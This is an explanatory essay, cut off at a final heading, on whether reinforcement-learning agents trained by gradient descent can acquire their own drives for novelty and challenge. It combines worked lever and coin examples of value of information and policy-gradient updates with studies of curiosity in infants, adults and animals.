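# Can agents trained by gradient descent develop their own drives for novelty and challenge?

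## What would count as a drive of the agent's own?

A drive, as the term is used here, is a trained agent's stable tendency to seek something even when seeking it brings no expected gain on the objective it was trained on. The usual model is infants, who seem to seek out new things for their own sake. In everyday speech, curiosity is the wish to find things out whether or not the knowledge is useful. Machine learning researchers borrowed the word decades ago and now apply it to several different mechanisms, some of which involve nothing like a wish. Answering whether an agent trained by gradient descent can develop a drive for novelty or challenge requires distinguishing between these mechanisms.

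### How training acts on a network

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns an input (the pixels of a screen, the words of a prompt) into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training requires a score for the output, often a loss, which is a measure of error to be reduced. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, a number that the environment or the designers assign to what the agent has just done. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would improve or worsen the score, and moves each weight a small step in the better direction. The update for a loss is w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the step. For a reward, the minus sign becomes a plus.

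An agent is a system that chooses actions. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in each situation. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rest of the standard vocabulary. The return is the reward accumulated over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The exploration–exploitation dilemma is the choice between actions that have produced the highest reward so far and actions the agent has tried too rarely to judge. When a neural network computes the policy, training makes actions that preceded high reward more likely in similar situations and actions that preceded low reward less likely.

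The update rule, which is outside the network, uses the reward to determine how the weights change. The network need not receive the reward as an input or represent it, and it need not choose actions because they produce reward.

Suppose designers train an agent in rooms full of closed boxes and reward it for each key it finds. Opening boxes turns up keys, so training strengthens whatever in the network leads the agent to open them. That might be something like "open a box if it may hold a key", or it might equally be "open whatever is closed". As long as every closed thing in the training rooms is a box that may hold a key, both rules earn the same reward, so gradient descent can't use the reward to distinguish them. If the agent is later put in a room where keys are worthless, it will keep opening boxes only if it learned the second rule, and in that case it has acquired a preference that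 nobody specified.

### Four things that go by the name of curiosity

The simplest candidate is random variation in behaviour. A designer can make an agent take a random action one time in twenty, or raise a language model's temperature, which flattens the probabilities from which it draws the next word. This produces new behaviour, but the agent does not choose it because it is new. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current agents built on language models explore only in this way. They contrast two agents that investigate a new material. One generates a spread of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and appends the failures to its context. The other keeps rival hypotheses, predicts how each candidate experiment would come out under each of them, runs the most informative one, and uses the revised hypotheses to choose the next. Amayuelas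 and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for systems of the second kind. Their criterion concerns how a system works, and designers could meet it by building in a drive for information by hand, so it does not settle where the drive came from.

Learned exploration is information-seeking that an agent acquired because it raised reward during training. If an agent trains on thousands of mazes, each with its exit in a different place, looking around first will earn more reward, so training will strengthen that behavior. The resulting behavior can look unrelated to reward. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a test problem with a "revealing" action that never earns anything in itself and that only an agent actively seeking information would select. Someone who watched only that step would see the agent forgo reward to learn something, but over the whole run the agent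 earns more because it then knows where the reward lies.

A novelty bonus is extra reward that designers add for new, surprising or learnable experience. Researchers call it intrinsic reward, as opposed to extrinsic reward, which comes from the environment. Ady and colleagues explain that designers either add it to the extrinsic reward or use it alone. The word "intrinsic" can mislead, because the bonus is intrinsic to the learning algorithm but acts on the weights from outside, just as the reward for keys does. An agent that trains on a novelty bonus and then seeks novelty is doing what its training objective rewarded.

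In the remaining case, the agent has a drive of its own because it seeks novelty even when the objective does not reward this in the situation at hand. The drive may well have originated in situations where exploring was rewarded, as with the agent that opens whatever is closed, but it continues without that reward.

A single choice will rarely show which of these is behind it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an everyday example. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and her AI assistant has to work out why. She may like vegetables better, in which case eating them is an end in itself (a terminal goal). Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case eating them is a means (an instrumental goal). Telling the two apart requires changing the circumstances, for instance by offering Alice an ice cream as healthy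 as the vegetables.

### Two levers

For exploration, we can vary how much use the agent can still make of what it finds out. For example, an agent might have T pulls in total and two levers to choose from. It knows that the left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever is new to it, with a 0.3 probability of always paying 1 and a 0.7 probability of always paying 0, so one pull is enough to find out which.

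If it never touches the new lever it collects 0.5T. Suppose instead that it tries the new lever first and then keeps whichever is better. With probability 0.3 it has found the good lever and collects T. With probability 0.7 it has wasted one pull and collects 0.5 on each of the remaining T − 1. On average that comes to

0.3T + 0.7 × 0.5(T − 1) = 0.65T − 0.35.

| Pulls (T) | Never try the new lever | Try it first | Difference |
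|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.60 | +0.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.15 | +1.15 |

Exploring raises the expected total reward if the agent has at least three pulls. The first pull of the new lever yields 0.3 on average, which is 0.2 less than the old lever. But the agent also learns whether the new lever is better, which adds an average of 0.15 to every later pull, because with probability 0.3 it can now earn 1 instead of 0.5. This gain is the value of information, the expected increase in later reward from finding something out before acting. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates it similarly, by comparing the expected returns of an agent that knows a given fact with those of an agent that does not. With T − 1 pulls left, the information is worth 0.15(T − 1), so one later pull does not make up for the 0.2 lost, but two do.

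Now set T to 1. No later pull remains, the information is worth exactly nothing, and the cost of 0.2 still stands. An agent that cares only about the payout, and has the odds right, pulls the old lever. The new one becomes the better choice only for an agent that adds more than 0.2 for novelty itself. (At T = 2 an addition of just over 0.05 would do, which is why the last pull is the most demanding place to look.)

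We can therefore test for such a drive, with levers or in many other settings, by checking whether the agent still seeks novelty when the information is useless or seeking it lowers reward. An agent that stops once exploring no longer increases its reward has shown only learned exploration, however eagerly it explored at first.

### What people do with useless information

Psychologists have run similar tests on humans. In the Horizon Task, which Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in detail in *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, participants choose between two slot machines with different average payouts. In some games the experimenter first has them play one machine once and the other three times, so that they know less about one of the two. They then get either one free choice or six. With six free choices, people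 leaned more towards the machine they knew less about and chose more erratically. Both changes make sense if people explore in order to use what they learn. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, which uses the same task, treats the games with one free choice as a baseline, in part because individuals differ in how much they like or dislike ambiguous options regardless of any use. A taste for the unknown as such would be part of that baseline, so the comparison would subtract out what a search for a drive needs to measure.

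Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. In two experiments, 80 participants played a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chances. While they waited for the result, they could watch one of two sets of cards turn over. Only one set revealed the outcome early, and participants knew that neither could alter their chances. Watching the informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the experimenters deducted from the winnings. Someone who only wanted to maximise money would never pay, but the participants did, though less often as the price rose. They gave up 2.87 percent of their available winnings in the first experiment and 2.75 percent in the second. According to *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, people in related experiments have made physical efforts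 and even endured pain for this kind of information.

So people pass the test, but that doesn't show exactly what they value. The model that best fitted most of the participants in Bennett and colleagues' first experiment assumed a dislike of drawn-out uncertainty, which is different from a liking for new things. The lever test could distinguish the two if the agent were promised that it would be told afterwards, without any loss of reward, what the new lever would have given. An agent that only dislikes not knowing would then have no reason to pull the new lever.

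### Running the test on a trained agent

An artificial agent can fail to maximise reward for reasons that have nothing to do with novelty, and most of the work in designing a good test is ruling these out. An agent with a sufficiently random policy will sometimes choose the new lever on the last pull, and an agent that prefers gambles will do so often. A second test controls for both by replacing the new lever with a familiar one that gives a reward of 1 at random on three pulls in ten. A single pull has the same odds as before, but the agent has nothing left to discover, so only the extra pulls that the new lever gets over the familiar one count as evidence of a drive for novelty.

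The agent may also be relying on odds that were right in training but are wrong now. If six in ten of the unfamiliar levers in its training paid out, then pulling one on the last turn is the profitable choice based on its experience. And an agent whose training games all lasted fifty pulls has had no chance to learn that a last pull is different. It may try the new lever out of habit and drop the habit after a few short games. A drive is defined as a stable tendency, so a habit that is corrected this quickly doesn't qualify, though I doubt anyone could draw the line sharply.

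Two further signs help with cases like that. First, the drive should persist in new settings. An agent that seeks novelty among levers should also seek it among unopened files, unvisited rooms or unfamiliar topics, including in settings that resemble nothing in training. Second, the agent should lose interest in an object once it is no longer new. Ady and colleagues list "cessation when satisfied" among the marks of human curiosity. A reader who has learned how the hero escaped does not go back to the same page to find out again, whereas an animal that gets food from a lever keeps pressing it. An agent that pulls the new lever, gets nothing and pulls it again has some attachment to that lever, perhaps to its colour or position, that novelty does not explain.

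The other sign is that the choice stays the same when it is worded differently. This matters most for language models, because their answers can change with the phrasing of a question or the order of the options. If a model picks "the unread report" but passes over "the report you have not opened yet", its choice depends on the wording. Prices and rewards can also distort the result. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which combines verbal and behavioural tests, rewards disrupted the preferences that the agent had stated. The same agent often lost track of its coins and sometimes acted as if it had none, even though it had plenty left and was shown its balance. A price tests a preference only if the agent understands the price, so a tester has to check that first.

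None of this can replace knowledge of how the agent was trained. One agent might receive a novelty bonus of 0.25 for the first pull of any new lever, while another acquires an equally strong preference for novelty from training that never rewarded novelty as such. The two would behave alike on the last pull, and we could tell only from the record of the training objective that designers had built the preference into the first agent.

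### Why challenge needs its own test

Pulling the levers takes no skill, so they cannot reveal a drive for challenge, meaning a tendency to seek difficulty that one can master. In *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues (2014) make a corresponding distinction in the psychology of motivation between knowledge-based motivations, which respond to new or surprising information, and competence-based ones, which respond to the learning of skills. The two can favor opposite choices. A new lever stops being new after one pull, while a hard piano piece may keep a player interested for months even though almost every note is already familiar.

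In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) varied novelty and difficulty separately. Their 52 participants chose which short game to play next from a set of 7 or 64, depending on the version of the task. In each game they pressed a key to intercept dots moving across a screen, and faster dots made the game harder. They earned 12 dollars an hour regardless of their choices or performance. People began with easy games and worked upwards, and they repeated the more challenging ones far more often than random choice would predict, which a taste for novelty alone would not lead them to do. Novelty also had a separate effect, since a group that could request new dot sequences at any given speed chose faster games on average. Even with 64 games available, most participants tried the hardest, where they caught about one dot in ten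 and had no prospect of mastery. Baranes and colleagues infer that participants wanted both to know the range of available tasks and to get better at them.

A test for an artificial agent can follow the same plan. The tester offers three sets of equally unfamiliar puzzles, which the agent solves 95, 60 and 2 percent of the time, and gives a reward of 1 for each solution. Choosing the middle set over the easiest lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.35 per puzzle. An agent with a drive for challenge should accept some loss of reward for the middle set, leave the near-impossible set alone, and move to harder puzzles as the middle set becomes easy. The move to harder puzzles is expected only if the agent can improve during the test. Its weights are usually fixed by then, so any improvement has to come from memory or from what has accumulated in its context.

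As with the levers, an agent may choose hard tasks because it earned more reward for them in training. A liking for success can also hide an appetite for difficulty. *Leveling up fun*, which draws on large sets of ratings by video-game players, finds that enjoyment rises with difficulty up to a point and then falls, but also that completing easy levels raised players' ratings. An agent that settles on the easy puzzles may therefore have some appetite for difficulty but a stronger one for success. Rewarding every attempt equally, solved or not, and withholding the score until the end would weaken the pull of success and make any appetite for difficulty easier to detect.

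## How far does the comparison with infants hold?

Experiments going back more than seventy years show that young animals and children explore without outside reward. The implications for artificial agents depend on which part of an animal's history we compare with a network's training.

### Exploring without pay

In the early twentieth century, the leading theories of motivation traced behaviour to bodily needs and the avoidance of harm. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) surveys findings that were hard to explain with these theories. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle that opened only if they worked six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. Although the monkeys could see that it held no food, they kept at it until they could open it with high accuracy. Harlow found that their learning curve looked like that of animals working for food or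 water. Since the puzzle stayed the same from one attempt to the next, novelty alone can't explain why they persisted.

Other animals explore even when it delays a meal or causes them pain. Rats that had gone 24 hours without food returned to a cage with fresh bedding and explored the bedding before they ate. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to reach new areas. Rhesus monkeys gave up juice to learn the outcome of a gamble, even though they could not use the information. Octopuses touched food more often when they were hungry, but hunger did not change how often they handled plastic toys, which suggests that they did not mistake the toys for food. Individuals vary widely, though. In a survey of more than 200 zoo species, one hedgehog only bristled at the objects in its cage, while another chewed them and carried them about.

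*Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* reports a working definition from animal research that is close to the lever test. Under that definition, a curious animal gives up a reward for information, gets no immediate benefit from it, and seeks it more when there is more to learn. The definition excludes only immediate benefits. A rat that crosses the electrified floor may find the layout useful next week, and exploring does seem to help in the long run. In one experiment that Nagel describes, researchers chased rats around an arena with a noisy remote-controlled car. Rats that had grown up with toys and tunnels to explore found the hidden way out within three minutes, and rats from bare cages did not.

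None of this shows that rats explore in order to gain a later benefit. In *Motivation Reconsidered* (1959), the psychologist Robert White argued that hunger and similar drives could not account for play and manipulation. He proposed a separate motive, "effectance", which an animal satisfies by having an effect on its surroundings. On his account, the biological use of this motive is to build competence, but a child can play without having that use in mind. An animal can therefore explore for the sake of exploring, even if natural selection favored exploration because it was useful.

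In 1966 Daniel Berlyne, who helped found the study of curiosity, argued that play and exploration appear too early in life for animals to have learned them by association with food or comfort. If he was right, the drive to play and explore comes before most learning.

### What holds an infant's attention

Experimenters can't easily make a baby give something up for information, so they measure what it looks at and picks up. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of short animations. In each one, a screen rose and fell repeatedly, sometimes revealing a toy. The probability that the toy appeared ranged from 0 to 1 across animations, and each animation ran until the infant looked away for a second.

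To measure how surprising each event was, Kidd and colleagues computed what an ideal learner would have expected after watching the same sequence. The surprisal of an event is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the learner gave it beforehand. Suppose the toy has appeared ten times out of ten. A learner that started with no expectation either way now gives it a probability of 11/12, so another appearance has a surprisal of 0.13 bits and an empty space has a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely at around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.42.

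The effect was small in this experiment and clearer in a second one, where 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes. Each one-unit increase in squared distance from the average surprisal, with distance measured in standard deviations, multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 with one box and by 1.31 with three. Kidd and colleagues do not claim that surprisal alone guides attention. *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* reports the same pattern in monkeys, so it is not unique to humans.

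The infants behaved more as if they wanted information they could handle than as if they simply wanted novelty, which would have kept them watching the most surprising events. What infants can handle also changes. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* cites several studies in which the highest level of visual complexity that infants preferred rose with age. A drive for challenge that kept pace with ability would produce this shift, although better eyesight might also produce some of it.

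Surprise also affects how infants explore objects. In the last of four experiments in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015), 40 eleven-month-olds watched a toy do something ordinary or apparently impossible. Some saw it roll down a ramp and either stop at a wall or turn up on the far side. Others saw an experimenter push it along a surface, where it either stayed supported or went over the edge without falling. Each infant then had 60 seconds with that toy and a new one. Those who had seen an ordinary event showed no preference, while those who had seen an apparently impossible one spent more time on the toy involved. They also tended to bang the toy that had seemed to pass through a wall and to drop the toy that had seemed to float.

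These infants preferred the less novel of the two toys. Perez and Feigenson (2022) investigated why in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*. They first repeated the wall experiment with 46 infants. After the impossible event, infants spent an average of 3.8 seconds longer on the familiar toy than on the new one, compared with 0.1 seconds longer after the ordinary event. They then showed 20 other infants the same impossible event and turned the wall round to reveal a large hole in it. The preference for the familiar toy disappeared, and infants spent 1.6 seconds longer on the new one. When they repeated this with another 20 infants, the difference was 0.1 seconds, but this time the contrast with infants who had received no explanation was only marginally significant.

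If surprise merely excited the infants, the hole should have made no difference. They seem to have wanted an explanation, and their interest ended when they had what they needed, which was one of the marks of curiosity in adults. A creature that wants explanations may not particularly like new things, just as the people who paid to see lottery cards early may only have disliked waiting in doubt.

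*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* questions whether banging and dropping are deliberate tests. A surprise might just make an infant's actions more varied, and over many occasions the infant would keep the informative ones. The "testing" would then be a habit learned from experience, much like learned exploration in an artificial agent. The results on banging and dropping can't settle whether the tests are deliberate, because they come from groups of ten infants and one of the two key comparisons fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* notes a further dispute over whether infants look longer at impossible events only because those events have distinctive visual features. That explanation is harder to defend for the experiment with the hole,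 because infants there saw the same impossible outcome and looked at the wall for about as long whether or not it had a hole.

### Learning progress

*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child drawn only to surprising events could get stuck on random ones, such as the pattern of raindrops. Information gain avoids this problem because it measures only how much an event improves the learner's model of what is going on. A learner that knows a coin is fair still gets one bit of surprisal from each toss, but the tosses no longer improve its model.

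Learning progress applies the same idea to whole activities. It is the rate at which a learner's errors on an activity are falling. A simple version compares two stretches of recent attempts of equal length:

LP = e₁ − e₂,

where e₁ is the share of errors in the earlier stretch and e₂ the share in the later one. (Dividing by the number of attempts between them would turn the difference into a rate without changing which activity comes out ahead.) Take someone who has made 20 recent attempts at each of four activities.

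| Activity | Errors in attempts 1–10 | Errors in attempts 11–20 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying a familiar knot | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Playing a new piano passage | 7 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Guessing coin tosses | 5 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Juggling, after a long break | 2 | 5 | −0.3 |

A learner that seeks progress practises the piano while it is still improving. It ignores a knot it has already mastered and a coin whose flips nobody can learn to predict, even though it eventually makes more errors on the coin than on the piano. A learner that prefers medium difficulty would have trouble telling the piano from the coin, since at some point their error rates are the same.

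The formula above handles juggling poorly, because a learner would avoid a skill that it is losing. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for taking the absolute value of the change in performance, so that losses attract attention as well as gains. They point to evidence that people explore more when a task suddenly becomes unpredictable, and they concede that no standard formula exists. A drawback of their version is that chance also changes performance. When a learner guesses coin flips, its error rates over two runs of ten guesses differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone, so a learner with a short memory would see progress where there was none.

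Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, looked for this kind of sensitivity in 382 adults playing an online game. Participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked and found out at once whether they were right. The monsters came in four families. In the easiest, one visible feature determined the answer. The second added an irrelevant feature, in the third the answer depended on two features together, and in the fourth the answers were random. After 15 compulsory guesses on each family, participants made 250 more on whichever families they liked. They received one dollar regardless of how they did. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test and gave the other 186 no goal except to finish.

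They then modelled each person's choices by giving every family a value at every moment,

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP,

where PC is the share of correct guesses in the last 15 and LP is the absolute difference between the earlier and later parts of the same stretch. The weights w show how much the person cared about each. For about three quarters of the people without a goal, this model fitted better than models with only one of the two terms. Among all participants, those guided mainly by learning progress mastered the three learnable families in 64 percent of cases. The figure for those who mainly sought out errors was 35 percent, because they spent too long on the random family.

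That people track their progress does not mean that they all seek it. Among participants without a goal, the weight on learning progress averaged only 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a wide spread, so many must have steered away from activities where their performance was changing. As a group they also favoured the easiest family, on which they spent 33 percent of their guesses. Yet 52 of the 186 mastered all three learnable families, with no test ahead and no extra money for it. An unpaid drive for challenge exists in some adults, then, though this experiment gives no reason to think it universal. (Short stretches of luck would also have registered as progress in this measure, which makes the weights somewhat unreliable.)

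Children show something similar. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children could switch characters whenever they liked, and they tended to choose characters that were newer to them or on which they could make more progress. Novelty and progress each had a separate effect on their choices. In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli, Serino and colleagues compared infants' eye movements with the calculations of an ideal learner. How surprising an item was, how predictable the sequence was overall, and how much progress the infant could make in learning it all helped explain how quickly infants looked and how long they kept looking.

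### Evolution as the training run

One way to connect these findings to machine learning is to treat natural selection as a slow outer loop and childhood as a fast inner loop nested within it. Over many generations, selection shapes the brain's reward systems, which determine what an animal finds satisfying. During childhood, the animal learns from those satisfactions. Selection acts only on survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that want food, warmth, company and, evidently, new things to look at.

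Gradient descent could correspond to either evolution or learning within a lifetime. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that training a network resembles evolution at least as much as it resembles an animal's learning. If so, childhood corresponds to what the trained agent learns within a single task, using its memory while its weights stay fixed. Rats and monkeys are then encouraging precedents, because evolution never rewarded novelty as such but still produced animals that make sacrifices for it. Gradient descent might do the same if exploring regularly led to reward and the agent could not know in advance what it would need to find out.

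Alternatively, we can compare the designers' choice of reward to evolution (though researchers have also automated that choice with computer searches) and gradient descent to learning in childhood. This reading is much less encouraging. An infant begins learning with a reward system that already favours certain kinds of information, and the agent would begin with whatever reward its designers chose. If they reward only keys, the analogy gives us no reason to expect the agent to develop a liking for novelty on its own.

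Berlyne's point about timing matters because, if curiosity is largely inherited, infants do not show that learning within a lifetime can create a drive from rewards for something else. They would then support the claim that gradient descent creates drives only if gradient descent is compared to evolution. The infant experiments do not establish that curiosity is inherited, since even their youngest participants already had seven months of visual experience. In *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*, infants saw many sequences in which the early items were informative and the later ones much less so, and they learned to give less weight to the irrelevant items. Some of what looks like a built-in strategy at eight months may therefore be learned. Animals are better evidence for inheritance. A nineteenth-century study that Nagel cites describes rats whose curiosity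 already outweighed their fear at three weeks.

### Infancy as pretraining

In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024), Rhodri Cusack, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Christine Charvet instead compare human infants' long period of helplessness to the pretraining of a foundation model. During pretraining, a large network learns from a broad stock of data, often by predicting missing or upcoming pieces. It does nothing useful during this phase, but engineers can later adapt it to particular jobs. Cusack and colleagues argue that comparisons across species do not support the traditional explanation that infants are helpless because they are born with unusually immature brains. They suggest that infants use the helpless months to learn general representations, on which they later build quickly.

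This hypothesis is about knowledge, and its implications for drives are rather different from those of the evolutionary comparison. Prediction error changes the weights of a network that only predicts, but the network takes no actions, so it can't seek out material on which its errors are falling. An infant can turn its eyes away months before it can walk, and the looking experiments suggest that it does so selectively. So if infancy is pretraining, curiosity helps supply the data and must be present during pretraining, and the comparison offers no mechanism by which prediction alone would create it.

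A network pretrained on human writing absorbs descriptions of curious people and may come to act like them. Its behaviour would then come from imitating people who already had the drive, which is not how infants become curious.

### How little the genome can specify

Zador's main argument concerns how much information can pass from one generation to the next. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries two bits, which means the genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or roughly 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Specifying which neuron a connection targets takes about 37 bits, so the whole wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome.

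The genome must therefore encode compact rules for growing connections rather than a list of them. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. Many animals walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, and he thinks evolution found wiring rules good enough to make such behaviour innate, along with a readiness to learn particular things quickly.

By this argument, a genome could carry a tendency to attend to half-understood events. That tendency may take only a short rule to specify, and it works for toys, tools and languages that did not exist when selection shaped it. Facts about particular objects are too numerous to inherit and go out of date too fast. Selection should therefore favor passing on ways of learning, while each child has to learn the facts again.

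A trained network faces no such restriction. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, and engineers can copy them exactly into the next machine, knowledge included. This is close to the reason the essayist Gwern Branwen gives for thinking that copied networks need no play. If the weights already hold the answers to every task the agent will meet, curiosity gives it no advantage, so training does not favour curiosity. Training does favour it when tasks vary too much for any set of weights to store their solutions in advance, as in the thousands of mazes with exits in different places. The lack of a bottleneck therefore weakens the evolutionary comparison for agents trained on a fixed set of problems, but leaves it largely intact for agents that must keep learning after training ends.

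### Who chooses the experience

Infants also differ from networks in how they get their data. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. An experimenter then demonstrated how to use either the object the infant had pointed at or the other one. Ten minutes later, infants reproduced the functions of chosen objects significantly more often, though they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely. Their interest affected both which experience they got and how much they learned from it.

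During pretraining, a network sees data that its engineers collected, in an order they set. Any preferences it might form don't affect the next batch of data, so a preference for learnable material could not improve its training, and gradient descent could not strengthen it for that reason. An infant's curiosity does affect what the infant experiences next, and so changes what it knows a month later.

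A learner that can only observe cannot always make up for this with more data from the same source. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of able students who finish their homework soonest and get the highest grades. Someone who only observes them might conclude that struggling students should work less. The probability of a high grade among students who happen to work little, p(y|x), is different from the probability if a teacher makes students work little, p(y|do(x)). An agent that can intervene finds the second probability by trying. Infants intervene whenever they bang a toy, and Lange and Kording treat curiosity as part of how humans cope with a world that keeps producing new situations. Agents trained by reinforcement are more like infants in this respect than networks that only predict, because their actions determine what they see next.

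A child has one body and one lifetime, so a fall can end its exploring for good, and it can't recover an hour spent on raindrops. Natural selection would therefore be expected to favour children who limit their exploration and leave what they cannot learn. A simulated agent, by contrast, can fall off the same ledge a million times and restart at the top each time. Its designers can let it stumble on rewards by random action, using little more than computing time. Unless they penalise wasted steps or fatal mistakes, training is much less likely to produce the selective curiosity seen in the infant experiments.

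## How does the training environment decide what is reinforced?

The consequences of a wasted step or a fatal fall shape an agent only through updates to its weights. Each update depends on an action the agent took and the reward that followed. The environment therefore influences the agent's habits in two ways, by rewarding some actions and by determining what else is present when they are rewarded.

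### From reward to weights

Reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the policy directly go by the name of policy-gradient methods. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the agent draws an action at random according to its policy's probabilities, and the environment returns a reward. The algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have made that action more probable, and makes those changes in proportion to the reward. For a single choice, the update is

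w ← w + η R ∇ log π(a|s),

where w stands for the weights, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the size of the step. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which the weights must move to make a more probable. If the agent acts many times before a reward arrives, the algorithm makes one such update for each action, using the return from that point on in place of R. Averaged over many tries, these updates move the weights in the direction that raises expected reward fastest.

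A reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely. Most current algorithms subtract a baseline from R, so an action becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a critic, a second network (or a second output of the same one) that learns to estimate the return from each situation. The policy is then called the actor.

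The formula doesn't identify which actions caused a reward. If an agent turns left, then opens a box and is rewarded for finding a key, the update strengthens both actions. Over many episodes, the left turn will come before failure as often as before success, so its updates average out. But updates accumulate for any behavior that regularly accompanies reward, even if it doesn't cause the reward.

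The formula also contains no update for an action the agent didn't take. An agent that never opens boxes never gets what is inside them, so training can't directly strengthen box-opening, however much the boxes hold. An untried action can still become more likely indirectly, because it shares weights with a rewarded one or because everything the agent did try went badly. The agent must therefore explore at first by chance, or because its designers made it do so, before reward can turn exploring into a habit.

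### Novelty and the coin

This example uses invented numbers and is not evidence about real networks. An agent repeatedly chooses between a new option and a familiar one. Each time, exactly one of them holds a reward of 1, and the other holds nothing. The new option holds the reward 80 percent of the time. The agent has a single weight w on novelty and picks the new option with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The weight starts at 0, so p starts at one half.

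| What happens | Probability | ∇ log π | Contribution to the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the new option, finds the reward | 0.40 | +0.5 | +0.20 |
| Picks the familiar option, finds the reward | 0.10 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Picks either option, finds nothing | 0.50 | ±0.5 | 0 |

The expected gradient is 0.15, so w rises. At any later point the gradient is 0.6 × p(1 − p), which is always positive, so w keeps growing, though ever more slowly. Rare behaviours are hard to strengthen because the gradient is also small when p is close to zero. If the agent had initially picked the new option once in a thousand times, the gradient would have been 0.0006, or 250 times smaller.

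Now suppose a coin always lies on the option with the reward, and the agent has a separate weight v for the coin. When the coin lies on the new option, the agent picks correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(v + w))). When it lies on the familiar option, the weights oppose each other and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−(v − w))). With both weights at 0, the first gradients are 0.15 for w and 0.25 for v.

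Following the coin is never a mistake, so v grows without limit. Following novelty is a mistake in the 20 percent of cases where the coin lies on the familiar option, and this eventually stops w from growing. Once v is large, the agent's chance of choosing wrongly is about e^(−(v + w)) when the two cues agree and e^(−(v − w)) when they disagree. The upward and downward pulls on w balance when

0.8e^(−(v + w)) = 0.2e^(−(v − w)),

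which gives e^(2w) = 4, or w = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Without the coin, the agent picks the new option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.69)), or about two times in three. This preference for novelty remains though it is no longer useful, since the coin alone was enough to find every reward. It can also lower the agent's reward. If the new option now holds the reward only 20 percent of the time, the agent earns an average of 0.40 per choice, compared with 0.50 for choosing at random and 0.80 for always taking the familiar option.

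With fixed weights, this agent would give up reward for novelty indefinitely. If training continued under the new odds with a step size of 0.1, about 48 average updates would bring w back to 0. Whether the tilt counts as a stable tendency therefore depends partly on whether training continues.

The size of the remaining tilt depends on how often novelty and reward coincided while the coin was there. If the new option held the reward with probability q, w settles at ½ ln(q/(1 − q)).

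| Share of cases in which the new option held the reward | w settles near | Chance of picking the new option without the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.69 | 33% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.69 | 67% |
| 95% | 1.47 | 81% |
| 99% | 2.30 | 91% |

At 100 percent, the coin is always on the new option, so both weights grow together and the formula has no finite answer. If someone then put the coin on the familiar option, the weights would cancel and the agent would choose at random. This tie occurs only because the example makes both signals equally strong. If the novelty signal were twice as strong as the coin signal, its weight would grow twice as fast and act on a doubled input. Novelty would then count four times as much as the coin, and the agent would choose the new option over the coin.

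### Running past the coin

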